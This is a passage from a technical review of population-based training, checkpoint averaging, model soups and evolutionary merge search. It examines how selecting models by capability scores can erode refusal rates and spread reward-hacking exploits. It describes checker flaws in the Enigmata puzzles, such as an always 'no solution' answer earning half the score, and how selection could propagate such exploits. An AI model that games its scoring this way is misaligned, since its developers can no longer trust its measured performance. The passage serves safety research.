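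AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, was trained in a population whose members had different roles, unlike in standard population-based training. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) describes a league of 12 agents that trained for 44 days. Three main agents trained to beat every opponent. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the whole league.

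AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a general account of the project, training every agent only to win is not enough, because agents forget how to beat old strategies and abandon useful ones that are hard to learn. In a simplified test by Vinyals and colleagues, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1,540 to 1,824. A developer could apply the same idea to safety by rewarding some agents for finding harmful behaviour in the others, although AlphaStar's exploiters looked only for ways to win.

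### Population-based training of language models

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) adapted population-based training to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or judge model checks each answer and the language model is rewarded for success. They compared a population of eight learners with eight independent runs that had the same starting model, hardware and training time. Each learner trained a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, on four graphics processors.

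They used four benchmarks:

- Enigmata contains logic puzzles such as Sudoku and Minesweeper.
- Nemotron mixes mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tasks.
- Gaia2 tests a personal assistant that works with email, calendars and other simulated applications.
- AppWorld tests agents that write code to complete everyday tasks in applications.

Xu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B, except on Gaia2, where they used the larger Qwen3.5-9B. They also repeated the Nemotron comparison with the 9B model. Learners trained for 66 hours each, or 90 on Gaia2, so each method used between 2,112 and 2,880 processor-hours per benchmark.

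#### How the population chooses

Xu and colleagues compare learners at the same accumulated running time. Some hyperparameters make training much slower, so comparing the latest checkpoints would favour learners that had done more training. DexPBT (2023), an earlier method for robotic hands and arms, compares learners after the same number of steps. It replaces the lowest-ranked learners even if they are only slightly behind, and changes the hyperparameters of those in the middle.

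Xu and colleagues wanted fewer replacements, because frequent copying reduces diversity and validation scores are noisy. Only the lowest 25% of learners, two out of eight, can change under the normal rule. What happens to them depends on how far they are behind the best learner. If $b$ is the best score and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, the thresholds are

$$\tau_{\text{mut}} = \max(0.1s,\ 0.02b), \qquad \tau_{\text{sel}} = \max(s,\ 0.05b).$$

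A learner whose deficit exceeds $\tau_{\text{mut}}$ but not $\tau_{\text{sel}}$ keeps its weights and gets altered hyperparameters. If the deficit exceeds both thresholds, the learner copies the weights of a randomly chosen strong learner or earlier checkpoint, mixes the two sets of hyperparameters and alters the result. With a best score of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points, $\tau_{\text{mut}}$ is 1.6 points and $\tau_{\text{sel}}$ is 4 points. A low-ranked learner at 79% would continue unchanged, one at 77% would get altered hyperparameters and one at 75% would copy weights from a strong learner or earlier checkpoint.

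These thresholds give limited protection against noise when the validation set is small. The sets had 512 tasks for Nemotron, 229 for Enigmata, 153 for Gaia2 and only 55 for AppWorld, with two attempts at each task. Suppose eight learners all had a true success rate of 80% on AppWorld. Even if the two attempts were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 3.8 points, and the lowest score would be about 11 points below the highest on average. If the learners' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average gap would still be about 7 points, well above a replacement threshold of about 4.

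Copying an equally good learner does not reduce the measured skill, but it can change unmeasured traits at random. Biologists call a similar process genetic drift. If the eight learners differed in how often they refused harmful requests, lucky scores could spread one learner's refusal behaviour through the population even if refusal and ability were unrelated. Drift has no consistent direction, so it would make some populations safer and others less safe.

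A minimum wait between changes limits how often a learner can be replaced, but replacement was still common. The Enigmata run with eight learners had 82 replacements, about ten per learner, with gradient training in between.

#### Results against independent runs

The table gives test success rates in percent, averaged over the last fifth of training. The "chosen" columns show the rate for the learner with the highest validation score, the one a developer would normally keep.

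| Test | Independent, mean | Population, mean | Independent, chosen | Population, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron, 4B model | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| Nemotron, 9B model | 55.0 | 63.8 | 59.4 | 64.1 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

The population also had a higher average score on Gaia2. Overfitting to the validation tasks cannot explain these gains, because the test tasks were not used for selection.

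The means overstate the benefit for a developer who needs only one model, because copying mainly improves the worst learners. On Enigmata, the population raised the mean score by 2.2 points but the chosen learner's score by only 0.1. On the AppWorld challenge test, the chosen independent learner beat the chosen member of the population by about 4 points. The population member with the lowest validation score also beat the one with the highest, by 67.2% to 64.2%, so the 55 validation tasks predicted performance on this harder test poorly.

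Copying also makes the members of a population similar. With the 9B model, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points in the population and 3.4 points in the independent runs. Eight members of one population therefore don't count as eight independent trials of the method. Xu and colleagues repeated the 4B Nemotron experiment with a new random seed and got a mean of 59.8%, close to the original 60.6%, so the advantage on that benchmark is unlikely to be due to luck.

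The benefit was much larger when the initial settings were poor. The researchers started Enigmata training with a learning rate twice as high as before, looser limits on each update and smaller batches. Independent runs improved at first, then dropped to an average of 40.9%. The population reached 76.4%, almost as high as with good settings. By the end, its median learning rate had fallen from 0.0001 to 0.000027.

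#### Which parts matter

Removing mutation made no clear difference on Enigmata when the initial settings were good, with a mean of 77.7% without it and 77.6% with it. With poor settings, copying alone prevented most of the collapse and reached 70.1%, while the full method, which adds mutation, reached 76.4%.

Mutation without copying was much less effective. On Nemotron, learners that changed their own hyperparameters but never copied each other averaged 52.2%, only 3 points above the independent runs. Eight new independent runs that used the population's final hyperparameters from the start beat the original independent runs but not the population. The 2017 experiments on DeepMind Lab had a similar result. Much of the benefit comes from passing on partly trained weights, which is also how an unmeasured change in behaviour would spread.

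Some of the measured gain may come from the evaluation temperature rather than the weights. This setting controls how random a model's answers are during testing. It had no effect on training, but mutation could change it. With the temperature fixed, the Nemotron mean was 58.6% instead of 60.6%. The second run with variable temperature scored 59.8%, so part of this small difference may be chance. Selection can still favour a setting that improves the test result without improving the model.

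### Teachers, students and merging

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) combines population-based training with merging. Four "teacher" adapters write programming problems and four "student" adapters try to solve them, all on the same frozen seven-billion-weight model. A program checks the answers. A teacher's reward increases as its student fails more often, but drops to zero if the student fails every time, so impossible problems bring no reward.

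Every ten training steps, the researchers replace the weakest quarter of each group with new adapters. They make these by altering one strong adapter or merging two, using DARE and other methods. The new adapters then resume gradient training, whereas a standard merge search only scores its candidates.

The baseline was a single adapter that wrote and solved its own problems. It learned to write easy ones, and by step 100 some required little more than multiplying a number by three. Its success rate during training was nearly perfect, while the population's rose and fell as teachers and students adapted to each other. But the population did better on outside tests, averaging 27.0% to the baseline's 17.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 38.2% to 34.1% across mathematics tests.

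Selection probably explains only part of this advantage. A single teacher and student, with no population to select from, beat the baseline on most benchmarks. The researchers conclude that separating the two roles is the main cause. The comparison also matched compute per adapter rather than in total, so the population of eight used about eight times as much training compute as the baseline.

### Safety, reward hacking and overfitting

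The papers covered here do not report whether population-based training changed refusal rates or other safety measures, so the direction and size of any effect are unknown. Such tests would make little sense for agents that play Capture the Flag, but they would be easy to add for language models. Neither language-model study penalised learners for moving away from the original model's outputs, a common way to limit unintended changes in behaviour.

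The papers also do not track how often models reward hacked, or earned a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Xu and colleagues did find and fix many such flaws in Enigmata before their main experiments. In two arithmetic games, the checker accepted operations that the rules forbade. In a sliding-tile puzzle, about half the boards were unsolvable, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the available score.

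Fresh test tasks would not have revealed these flaws, because Enigmata uses the same checking program for the training reward, the selection score and the final test score. A model that learned to exploit the program would improve on all three, and selection would spread the exploit to other learners. Detecting this requires a different checker or people who read some of the answers.

Overfitting to the validation score has received more attention. In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues used a separate classifier for images, and Xu and colleagues kept test tasks out of selection. PopuLoRA ranks adapters by an estimate of skill that is lower when the evidence is uncertain, so a few lucky results have less influence.

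A study of safety could reuse most of Xu and colleagues' design. Gradient-based self-improvement may weaken safety without any selection, so the independent runs would be needed as a control. If refusals fell by 4 points in independent runs and 7 in populations, training alone would account for 4 points, and selection and mutation for the other 3. Because members of a population copy each other, researchers would need several populations to distinguish such an effect from drift.

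Researchers could also test saved checkpoints. Xu and colleagues' method keeps a record of every evaluated learner, including its weights, for the whole run. Running a refusal test on these checkpoints would show whether the ones that spread through the population were less safe than the ones they replaced. This would take far less compute than training new populations, but because some checkpoints are related, the effective sample size would be smaller than the number of checkpoints.

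Developers could include safety in selection without a new algorithm. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li et al., 2019) describes a system that can store several scores for each model. One way to compare two models is to prefer one only if it is better on every score. Another is to rank the scores by priority and use the second only when the first is tied. With the second method, if accuracy came first and refusal second, refusal would almost never affect the choice, because exact ties in accuracy would be rare on a large test.

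## Experiments and developers' reports on averaging checkpoints

Developers average checkpoints because it often improves a model for almost no extra compute. The methods differ greatly in how much selection they involve. A greedy soup leaves out candidates that would lower its accuracy on held-out data. Averaging the last few checkpoints of one run involves hardly any selection, because the developer uses whatever the run saved last. In Price equation terms, averaging the last few checkpoints can change refusals only through transmission, which here means the averaging itself. A greedy soup can also change them through the covariance between accuracy and refusal.

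### Why averaging can work

If a model has a single weight $x$ and the loss $x^2$, its loss is lowest at zero. Training with a fixed learning rate tends to overshoot this minimum repeatedly, so the saved checkpoints lie on both sides of it. Averaging two checkpoints on opposite sides can give a better model than either, as in the first row of the table, but the results in the other rows are less favourable.

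| Loss function | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$, opposite sides | $x=-2$, loss 4 | $x=3$, loss 9 | $x=0.5$, loss 0.25 |
| $x^2$, same side | $x=2$, loss 4 | $x=3$, loss 9 | $x=2.5$, loss 6.25 |
| $(x^2-1)^2$, two minima | $x=-1$, loss 0 | $x=1$, loss 0 | $x=0$, loss 1 |

In the second row, the averaged checkpoint's loss is lower than 6.5, the mean of the two checkpoints' losses, but not lower than checkpoint A's. In the third row, both checkpoints are perfect but their average is bad, because a ridge of high loss separates the two minima.

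The first two rows follow a general rule. For a quadratic loss with curvature matrix $H$,

$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) = \tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) - \tfrac18(\theta_1-\theta_2)^{\top}H(\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the last term can only lower the result, so the averaged checkpoint's loss is no higher than the mean of the two checkpoints' losses. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study by the technology company ByteDance, extends this argument to many checkpoints. The gain is largest when the checkpoints' errors point in opposing directions and cancel.

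The third row is a failure of linear mode connectivity. Two models have this property if the loss does not rise noticeably along the straight line between their weights. The height of the ridge, or barrier, is

$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1+\alpha\theta_2\big) - (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) - \alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\Big].$$

In the third row $B=1$, and for linearly connected models it is close to zero.

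Shared training history makes connectivity much more likely. Wortsman and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights but showed them the data in different orders. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, the averaged models did no better than chance. When the two models shared the first part of their training, averaging them caused no drop in accuracy. Checkpoints from one run share almost all of their training, so averaging them usually doesn't reduce accuracy.

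Two checkpoints are connected only with respect to a particular loss. All the models on the line between them could predict web text equally well while the refusal rate dips halfway along, so a low barrier in prediction loss does not guarantee that averaging preserves the refusal rate.

### Uniform and greedy soups

Wortsman and colleagues start from models that share a pretrained base and differ in their fine-tuning hyperparameters. The uniform soup averages them all, while the greedy soup takes more steps:

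1. Rank the models by accuracy on held-out validation data and put the best one in the soup.
2. Average the next model with those already in the soup, and measure the validation accuracy of the result.
3. Keep the new model if accuracy has not fallen. Otherwise, leave it out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no models remain.

The greedy soup can't score below the best individual model on the validation data. That guarantee covers nothing else, including accuracy on new data.

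In their main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text, on ImageNet. They held out about 2% of the training images for building the soup. They also tested the resulting models on five collections of unusual images, such as sketches, that were not used in the selection. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | ImageNet | Unusual images |
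|---|---|---|
| Best individual model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best individual model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Uniform soup of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup of 5 | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble of all 72 | 81.19 | 50.77 |

An ensemble runs every model and combines their outputs, so it costs 72 times as much to use as a soup.

Accuracy on unusual images is a trait outside the fitness function here. The top two individual models were half a point apart on ImageNet but four points apart on unusual images, so the selection score was a poor guide to the other trait. The greedy soup scored 1.1 points higher than the uniform soup on ImageNet, the measure used for selection, but 0.7 points lower on unusual images. A single comparison can't establish a trade-off. The greedy soup also beat the best individual model on unusual images by 2.9 points, so averaging raised accuracy on them far more than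 selection lowered it.

With a larger image model, the greedy soup combined 14 of 58 candidates and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record in 2022. The candidate that did best on validation data reached 90.72%. Gains on four text classification tasks ranged from 0 to 1.4 points.

Selection also helps keep out models that average poorly. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers mainly between models fine-tuned at high learning rates. Those models also had low accuracy, so the greedy procedure left them out, while a uniform soup would have included them.

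*Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) took 70 of the released CLIP models and merged all 2,415 possible pairs. Many merged models were worse than the better of their two parents on both ImageNet and unusual images. The task vectors of the successful pairs tended to point in similar directions.

Part of that pattern may come from their merging method, Model Stock, which moves the average back towards the pretrained model when the parents disagree. If $\alpha$ is the angle between two task vectors in a layer, the method multiplies their average by

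$$\lambda = \frac{2\cos\alpha}{1+\cos\alpha}.$$

At a cosine of 0.8, the merge keeps 89% of the average change, but at 0.2 it keeps only 33%. Pairs with a low cosine therefore lose much of their fine-tuning, even if plain averaging would have worked. Wortsman and colleagues had found larger gains from plain averaging at wider angles, though they compared each merge with its parents' mean performance rather than with the better parent's.

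Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also built a greedy soup that selects models by the similarity of their task vectors. It starts from the most accurate model but uses no test questions after that, and it performed about as well as the original greedy soup. Although this filter doesn't favour accuracy at each step, it could still exclude a safety-trained model whose changes point in an unusual direction.

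### Averaging during pretraining

Li, Ma and colleagues tested averaging on a much larger scale. They trained dense models with 411 million to 70 billion weights and mixture-of-experts models with up to 200 billion. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The researchers held the learning rate constant for most of each run, then lowered it gradually in a stage called annealing.

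Averaging checkpoints from the constant stage improved most benchmark scores. On HumanEval, a programming test, it raised the score from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion weights and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion. Gains were smaller on tests where the larger models already did very well.

The researchers tested whether averaging could replace annealing by splitting a run after 1.4 trillion tokens and training each branch on another 250 billion. One branch kept the learning rate constant and the other annealed it. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints at first beat both branches, and later performed about as well as the annealed model. Developers can therefore use an average to estimate how good a model will be after annealing before they anneal it.

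The best spacing between checkpoints grew with model size. It was about 4 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion weights, 8 billion tokens for one with 13 billion weights, and 80 billion tokens for one with 100 billion weights. By the end of training, averaging 15 checkpoints scored almost a point higher than averaging three. The researchers settled on ten as a compromise between performance and the resources needed. Early in training, wide spacing and large numbers of checkpoints made the average worse because it included weights from the unstable first part of the run.

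Two opposing effects explain these results. Averaging $N$ checkpoints with independent errors cuts the expected squared error to $1/N$ of a single checkpoint's. But a uniform average is centred $(N-1)/2$ intervals before the latest checkpoint, so it lags behind the current model. The lag matters most early in training, when the model is improving quickly. It would also matter during safety training, because including checkpoints from before that training would undo part of it.

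The ByteDance study also used averaging to rescue a failed run. The researchers trained a small model at a very high learning rate until its loss jumped and did not recover. They averaged three checkpoints from before the jump and resumed training from the average, and the run continued normally.

Later training seems to reduce the effect of averaging. Models that continued pretraining from an averaged checkpoint did slightly better at first but ended at about the same level as those that continued from an ordinary one. Fine-tuning from an averaged checkpoint gave inconsistent gains and did not hurt performance. None of the 16 benchmarks in the study's overall score measures refusal, though a refusal score would mean little for base models that have had no safety training.

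#### A straight path through the weights

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, studied the path that averaged checkpoints follow during training. They describe the loss as a river valley, with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downhill. Ordinary checkpoints bounce between the walls, so the average of two neighbouring checkpoints has a lower loss than either. Averages of eight checkpoints lie near the floor, and the loss falls steadily along the line from one average to the next.

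The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For five consecutive averages, a single direction accounted for more than 94% of the variance. They call this a rank-1 subspace, meaning the averages lie almost on a straight line.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because each average shares seven of its eight checkpoints with the next. Even if a run moved at random through a space with millions of dimensions, with each interval's movement independent of the rest, a single direction would account for about 96% of the variance among five such averages, compared with 65% among five ordinary checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues argue that smoothing alone would not produce a line, but their argument concerns the shape of a long random walk, not a few overlapping averages.

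Extra-Merge provides better evidence by following the line. It starts at the latest average and moves forward in steps, each a tenth of the distance between the last two averages, measured along the line. It measures the validation loss after every step, stops when the loss exceeds its starting value, and keeps the point with the lowest loss. On language models with 124 million to 2 billion weights, this gave a lower loss than averaging alone, with no further training.

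Extra-Merge adds selection to checkpoint averaging, which otherwise involves little of it. On Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, the search was guided by the average benchmark score instead of the loss. Extra-Merge scored 57.47% across four benchmarks, compared with 57.07% for a uniform average and 56.88% for the latest checkpoint. If the same questions guided the search and supplied the final scores, the winner's curse could account for some of the 0.4-point gain over averaging. The search also goes beyond the saved checkpoints, so safety tests of those checkpoints would not cover the model it produces.

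#### Choosing the weights in an average

Some developers give checkpoints unequal weight. Li, Ma and colleagues found that favouring recent checkpoints helped early in training but made little difference later. In *QAM*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) derived weights intended to make the average imitate a run with a falling learning rate.

The uniform average of three checkpoints, $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, equals $\theta_0$ plus two-thirds of the first update and one-third of the second, as if the learning rate had fallen. But after a smaller first update, the second would have started from a different point and so been different too. QAM corrects for this by weighting the three checkpoints 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9. For a quadratic loss and plain gradient descent, the result is exactly the model that the smaller updates would have produced.

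Wang and colleagues tested the method on checkpoints of two public models, with 3 and 9 billion weights, using 15 tasks and nine settings for each model. The merged model beat the latest checkpoint in 219 of 270 comparisons. It beat the best individual checkpoint in 147, which is a demanding standard because the researchers chose that checkpoint separately for each task by its test score. Many of the comparisons share checkpoints and questions, so they are not independent.

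Over short windows, QAM did no better than an earlier weighting rule. Over the longest windows it usually did better, partly because the earlier rule sometimes failed badly. When the earlier rule was used to average 40 checkpoints spanning 1.56 trillion tokens, the resulting 9-billion-weight model had trouble generating answers to mathematics problems and scored 33 to 36 points lower on them than QAM's model. A rule that involves no selection can therefore produce a damaged model, and a developer won't notice the damage without testing the model.

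### Developers' use of averaging in base models

The South Korean company SK Telecom averaged checkpoints of A.X K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 688 billion parameters that it described in August 2026. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the company merged the last six checkpoints of pretraining and gave later ones more weight. The checkpoints were about 1.6 billion tokens apart and spanned about 8 billion tokens, or 0.1% of pretraining. The company reports that such merges were consistently stronger than any of the individual checkpoints, but it gives no figures in its account of the merging.

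This is close to averaging without selection, since a fixed rule determined which checkpoints were averaged. SK Telecom also merged before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, so the merge could not have erased the safety training done in that stage. Post-training included about 83,000 safety examples, just under 1% of the fine-tuning set, and reinforcement learning partly aimed at safety.

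In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe a less successful attempt in much more detail. Their model, Soofi S, has about 32 billion weights and was trained on nearly 27 trillion tokens. They made 22 merges from late checkpoints, including uniform averages, averages that favoured recent checkpoints and blends of two checkpoints. They compared these merges with the single checkpoint they would otherwise have released.

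The merge with the best average rank was a uniform average of 13 checkpoints. It raised German accuracy from 80.10% to 80.34% and lowered English accuracy from 77.39% to 77.28%. Prediction error fell slightly in German and rose even less in English. The researchers concluded that merging was not a decisive source of extra capability and kept the unmerged checkpoint.

Each of these merges was a simple average, but choosing among 22 of them is selection. An automatic rule based on average rank would have chosen a merge, since the best one ranked well above the unmerged checkpoint. The researchers did not follow that ranking because they didn't want to lose performance in English. They could consider that loss only because they had measured it, and the comparison included no measure of safety.

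A model merged before post-training may already have had some safety training. The data for Soofi S's annealing stage contained about 60 million tokens of safety examples, or 0.001% of the total. That is probably too little to have much effect, but if developers put more of these examples into pretraining, a bad merge could undo more safety training.

Larger developers have revealed less. Li, Ma and colleagues note that the technical reports for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 mention merging during pretraining but do not explain the methods in detail.

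### Merging after post-training

Merging threatens safety more directly when the parent models have had safety training. *Command A* (2025) describes how the Canadian company Cohere built a model with 111 billion weights by linearly merging expert models, each specialised in a different area. The merged model's scores were on average only 1.8% lower than the experts', and most were within 2.5% of the best expert's score, with the largest drop in programming.

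An average like this could hide a much larger fall in refusals. Suppose a developer tracked 50 equally weighted metrics. If 49 of them fell by 1% and the other, the refusal rate, fell by 40%, the average fall would be only about 1.8%.

Cohere also found that large changes in the experts' mixing weights shifted performance in each area by only 2% to 3%, and that very few candidate merges failed badly. Choosing among these candidates could do little damage to safety if safety were equally stable, but stable programming or question-answering scores don't show that it is.

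Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, did measure safety. They compared a merge of separately trained 7-billion-weight models with a model given further post-training in the ordinary way. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Safety | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 51.3 | 23.6 | 31.3 |
| Further post-training | 93.1 | 45.0 | 45.3 |
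| Merge, without mid-training | 78.5 | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| Merge, with mid-training | 9.1 | 0.3 | 6.5 |

Without mid-training, an additional stage between pretraining and post-training, the merged model kept about two-thirds of the safety improvement that further post-training achieved and less than half of the improvement in mathematics.

With mid-training, the merged model scored close to zero in mathematics and programming, so its safety score reflects general failure rather than a specific loss of refusals. Longer separate training probably moved the models too far apart to average, as in the example with two minima. This failure poses little danger in practice because any capability test would reveal it. The merge without mid-training is a more realistic concern because it still improved on the initial model overall, so a developer might release it.

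Neither study isolates the effect of selection. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) comes closer. It applied a greedy soup to a group of expert models, including one trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers selected experts by accuracy, then tested the merged models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Even with the most favourable length of expert training, the greedy soups refused only 9% of the requests at 0.8 billion weights, 12.5% at 2 billion and 23% at 4 billion.

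The paper suggests that greedy selection may have excluded the safety expert whenever it lowered accuracy. If so, selection directly removed a trait that the score doesn't measure. But plain averaging, which keeps every expert, also produced refusal rates of 25% or less. Diluting the safety expert's changes among those of the others could therefore explain most of the loss without any selection. A record of which experts were in each soup would help separate the two explanations, because dilution is possible only if the safety expert was included.

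## Experiments with evolutionary search over merges

The settings of a merge can matter as much as the choice of parent models. Akiba and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged three models using settings from a popular tutorial, and the result solved 35% of a set of Japanese mathematics problems. When they merged the same models using settings found by evolutionary search, the result solved 52%. Studies of this kind mostly select for skills rather than safety, but several also report scores on tasks that were not used in the search. These scores give some idea of how selection affects traits that are not measured during the search.

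### How CMA-ES works

CMA-ES stands for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It describes promising merge settings with a multivariate normal distribution, which one can picture as a cloud of points with a centre $m$, a width $\sigma$ and a shape given by a covariance matrix $C$. Each generation has four steps:

1. Sample several lists of merge settings from the cloud.
2. Build a merged model from each list and measure its score.
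3. Move the centre towards the settings of the best-scoring models.
4. Adjust the width and shape of the cloud.

*Hyper-ES* (2026), which applies evolutionary methods to language-model reasoning, sets out the update rules. The new centre is a weighted average of the best $\mu$ candidates:

$$m^{(t+1)} = \sum_{k=1}^{\mu} c_k\, x_k^{(t)}, \qquad c_k > 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{\mu} c_k = 1 .$$

Suppose the centre for one setting is 0.5, and the four best candidates, from best to worst, have values of 0.70, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.45. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the centre moves to 0.65.

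To set the width, the algorithm keeps a fading record $p$ of the centre's recent moves. It compares the length of this record with $\chi_n$, the length that random moves would produce on average:

$$\sigma^{(t+1)} = \sigma^{(t)} \exp\!\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\|p\|}{\chi_n} - 1\right)\right).$$

The constants $c_\sigma$ and $d_\sigma$ control how fast the width changes. If successive moves point the same way, they add up and the cloud widens, so the search moves faster. If they cancel out, the cloud narrows.

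The shape of the cloud reflects which settings succeed together. If the best merges tend to combine a high weight for one parent with a low weight for another, the cloud stretches in that direction and later samples contain more such combinations. The method works only if there are enough candidates for the number of settings. Six settings have 21 variances and covariances to estimate, which is feasible with a thousand candidates.

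Akiba and colleagues started every setting at 0.5 with a search width of 1/6. The default population size is $4 + \lfloor 3 \ln n \rfloor$ for $n$ settings. Three parents with two settings each give $n = 6$ and a population of 9, so the 1,000 trials run for about 111 generations.

They kept the trial with the highest score rather than the final centre of the search distribution, so that score probably overstates how well the model performs (the winner's curse).

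### The search for a Japanese mathematics model

The three parent models were a Japanese model, Shisa Gamma, and two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. All three have seven billion weights and descend from the same base model, Mistral-7B.

The 1,069 search problems and the 250 test problems came from the test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, because the mathematics parents had already trained on its training questions. Since both sets come from the same collection, a good test score shows that the model can solve new problems of this type, but not whether it can solve other kinds of mathematics problems.

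The table gives accuracy on the final test and the average score on nine Japanese language tests, both in percent. The search did not use the language tests.

| Model | Japanese mathematics | Japanese language tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese parent) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (mathematics parent) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (mathematics parent) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, no search | 4.4 | 63.7 |
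| DARE with TIES, no search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Stacked layers, no search | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| Weight merge, searched | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Layer merge, searched | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Weight and layer merge, searched | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The weight search raised accuracy by 16.8 points over the unsearched DARE-TIES merge, or 42 more problems out of 250. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to luck. The searched model scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 (50.4%) but well below GPT-4 (78.8%).

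A version that avoided WizardMath's restrictive licence by using another mathematics model scored 52.4%. The weight search reached 31.2% with two 13-billion-weight parents that scored 13.2% and 8.0%. The method therefore worked with more than one set of parents, and it also worked for a model that answers questions in Japanese about images.

The best merge gave the three parents similar weights that added up to nearly 2. In an ordinary average the weights add up to 1, which keeps the result between its parents. This merge amplified the parents' combined changes, so tests of models between the parents would not have covered it. The search also kept more of the Japanese parent's changes than of the others'. The researchers suggest this was because the Japanese parent had trained on far more data, and DARE tends to damage models trained that heavily when it discards many of their changes.

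### Searching over the order of layers

Akiba and colleagues also searched over which layers a model uses and in what order, leaving the weights inside each layer unchanged. A language model normally passes each token through its layers from first to last. A layer merge can instead send the token through layers of one parent, then layers of another.

Two parents with 32 layers each have 64 layers in total. Allowing any layer at each of dozens of steps would give far too many paths to search, so the researchers placed all the layers of parent A before those of parent B and lined up three copies of this sequence. They then searched over whether to include or skip the layer at each of the 192 positions, which still leaves $2^{192}$ possible paths, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$.

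A layer may receive unfamiliar input if a different layer now comes before it. The search therefore also chose scaling factors for the connections between layers. In the 13-billion-weight experiment, removing these factors lowered the combined merge's accuracy from 34.0% to 26.4%.

The researchers ran CMA-ES for 100 generations of 128 candidates. They scored each candidate on a batch of 200 problems and used another 200 to choose the final version. To avoid starting with nonsense, they set the initial values so that early candidates behaved much like parent A. The order of the parents therefore mattered, and swapping the two 13-billion-weight parents lowered accuracy from 23.2% to 12.8%.

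The layer search alone raised accuracy by 6.4 points over the best parent, much less than the weight search did. Applying the layer search to the weight merge and the Japanese parent produced the 55.2% model, which solved only eight more test problems than the weight merge. The researchers tried several pairings of parents and reported the best score. If they compared the pairings on the 250 test problems, the winner's curse could account for most or all of this eight-problem gain. The combined model also has ten billion weights instead of seven billion, so it takes more compute to run.

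The researchers also examined why the layer search helps. The path it found skipped layer 30 of the 13-billion-weight mathematics parent, and removing that layer from the parent itself raised the parent's accuracy from 8% to 10%. They conclude that layer merging can remove steps that are harmful for a particular task. The evidence is thin, since 2 points is only five problems. A layer that contributes nothing to mathematics could still contribute to refusals, and the search could then drop it without lowering the score.

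### What happened to tasks outside the score

The weight merge, which was selected for mathematics, averaged 4.4 points more than its Japanese parent on nine Japanese language tests. One of those tests was a version of the same mathematics benchmark, so the average overstates the improvement in general Japanese ability. Without that test, the gain is 2.5 points.

Some scores on the other eight tests rose and others fell. Compared with the Japanese parent, the weight merge gained 15.6 points in reading comprehension and 9.7 in quiz questions, but lost 6.4 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The combined weight and layer merge had the best mathematics score but lost 21.8 points on that last test. A developer who looked only at mathematics would have chosen it over the weight merge without noticing this loss.

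The layer merge did worse on the language tests than either of its parents, probably because of the stacking of layers rather than selection. Without the search, the stack averaged only 16.1%, and the search recovered much of the loss even though it scored candidates only on mathematics. This fits the theoretical case in which many candidates are broken, so the score and an unmeasured trait rise together. Refusals could benefit in the same way.

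Akiba and colleagues also repeated the weight search with the same parents but required the weights to add up to a fixed total. The new merge scored 50.0% in mathematics, close to the original merge's 52.0%, but 65.9% on the language tests, down from 70.5%. Two searches can therefore produce merges with similar results on the chosen score but larger differences on other tests.

The researchers did not test refusals. They left alignment out of the study and warned that the models might give factually flawed answers.

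#### Comparison with fine-tuning

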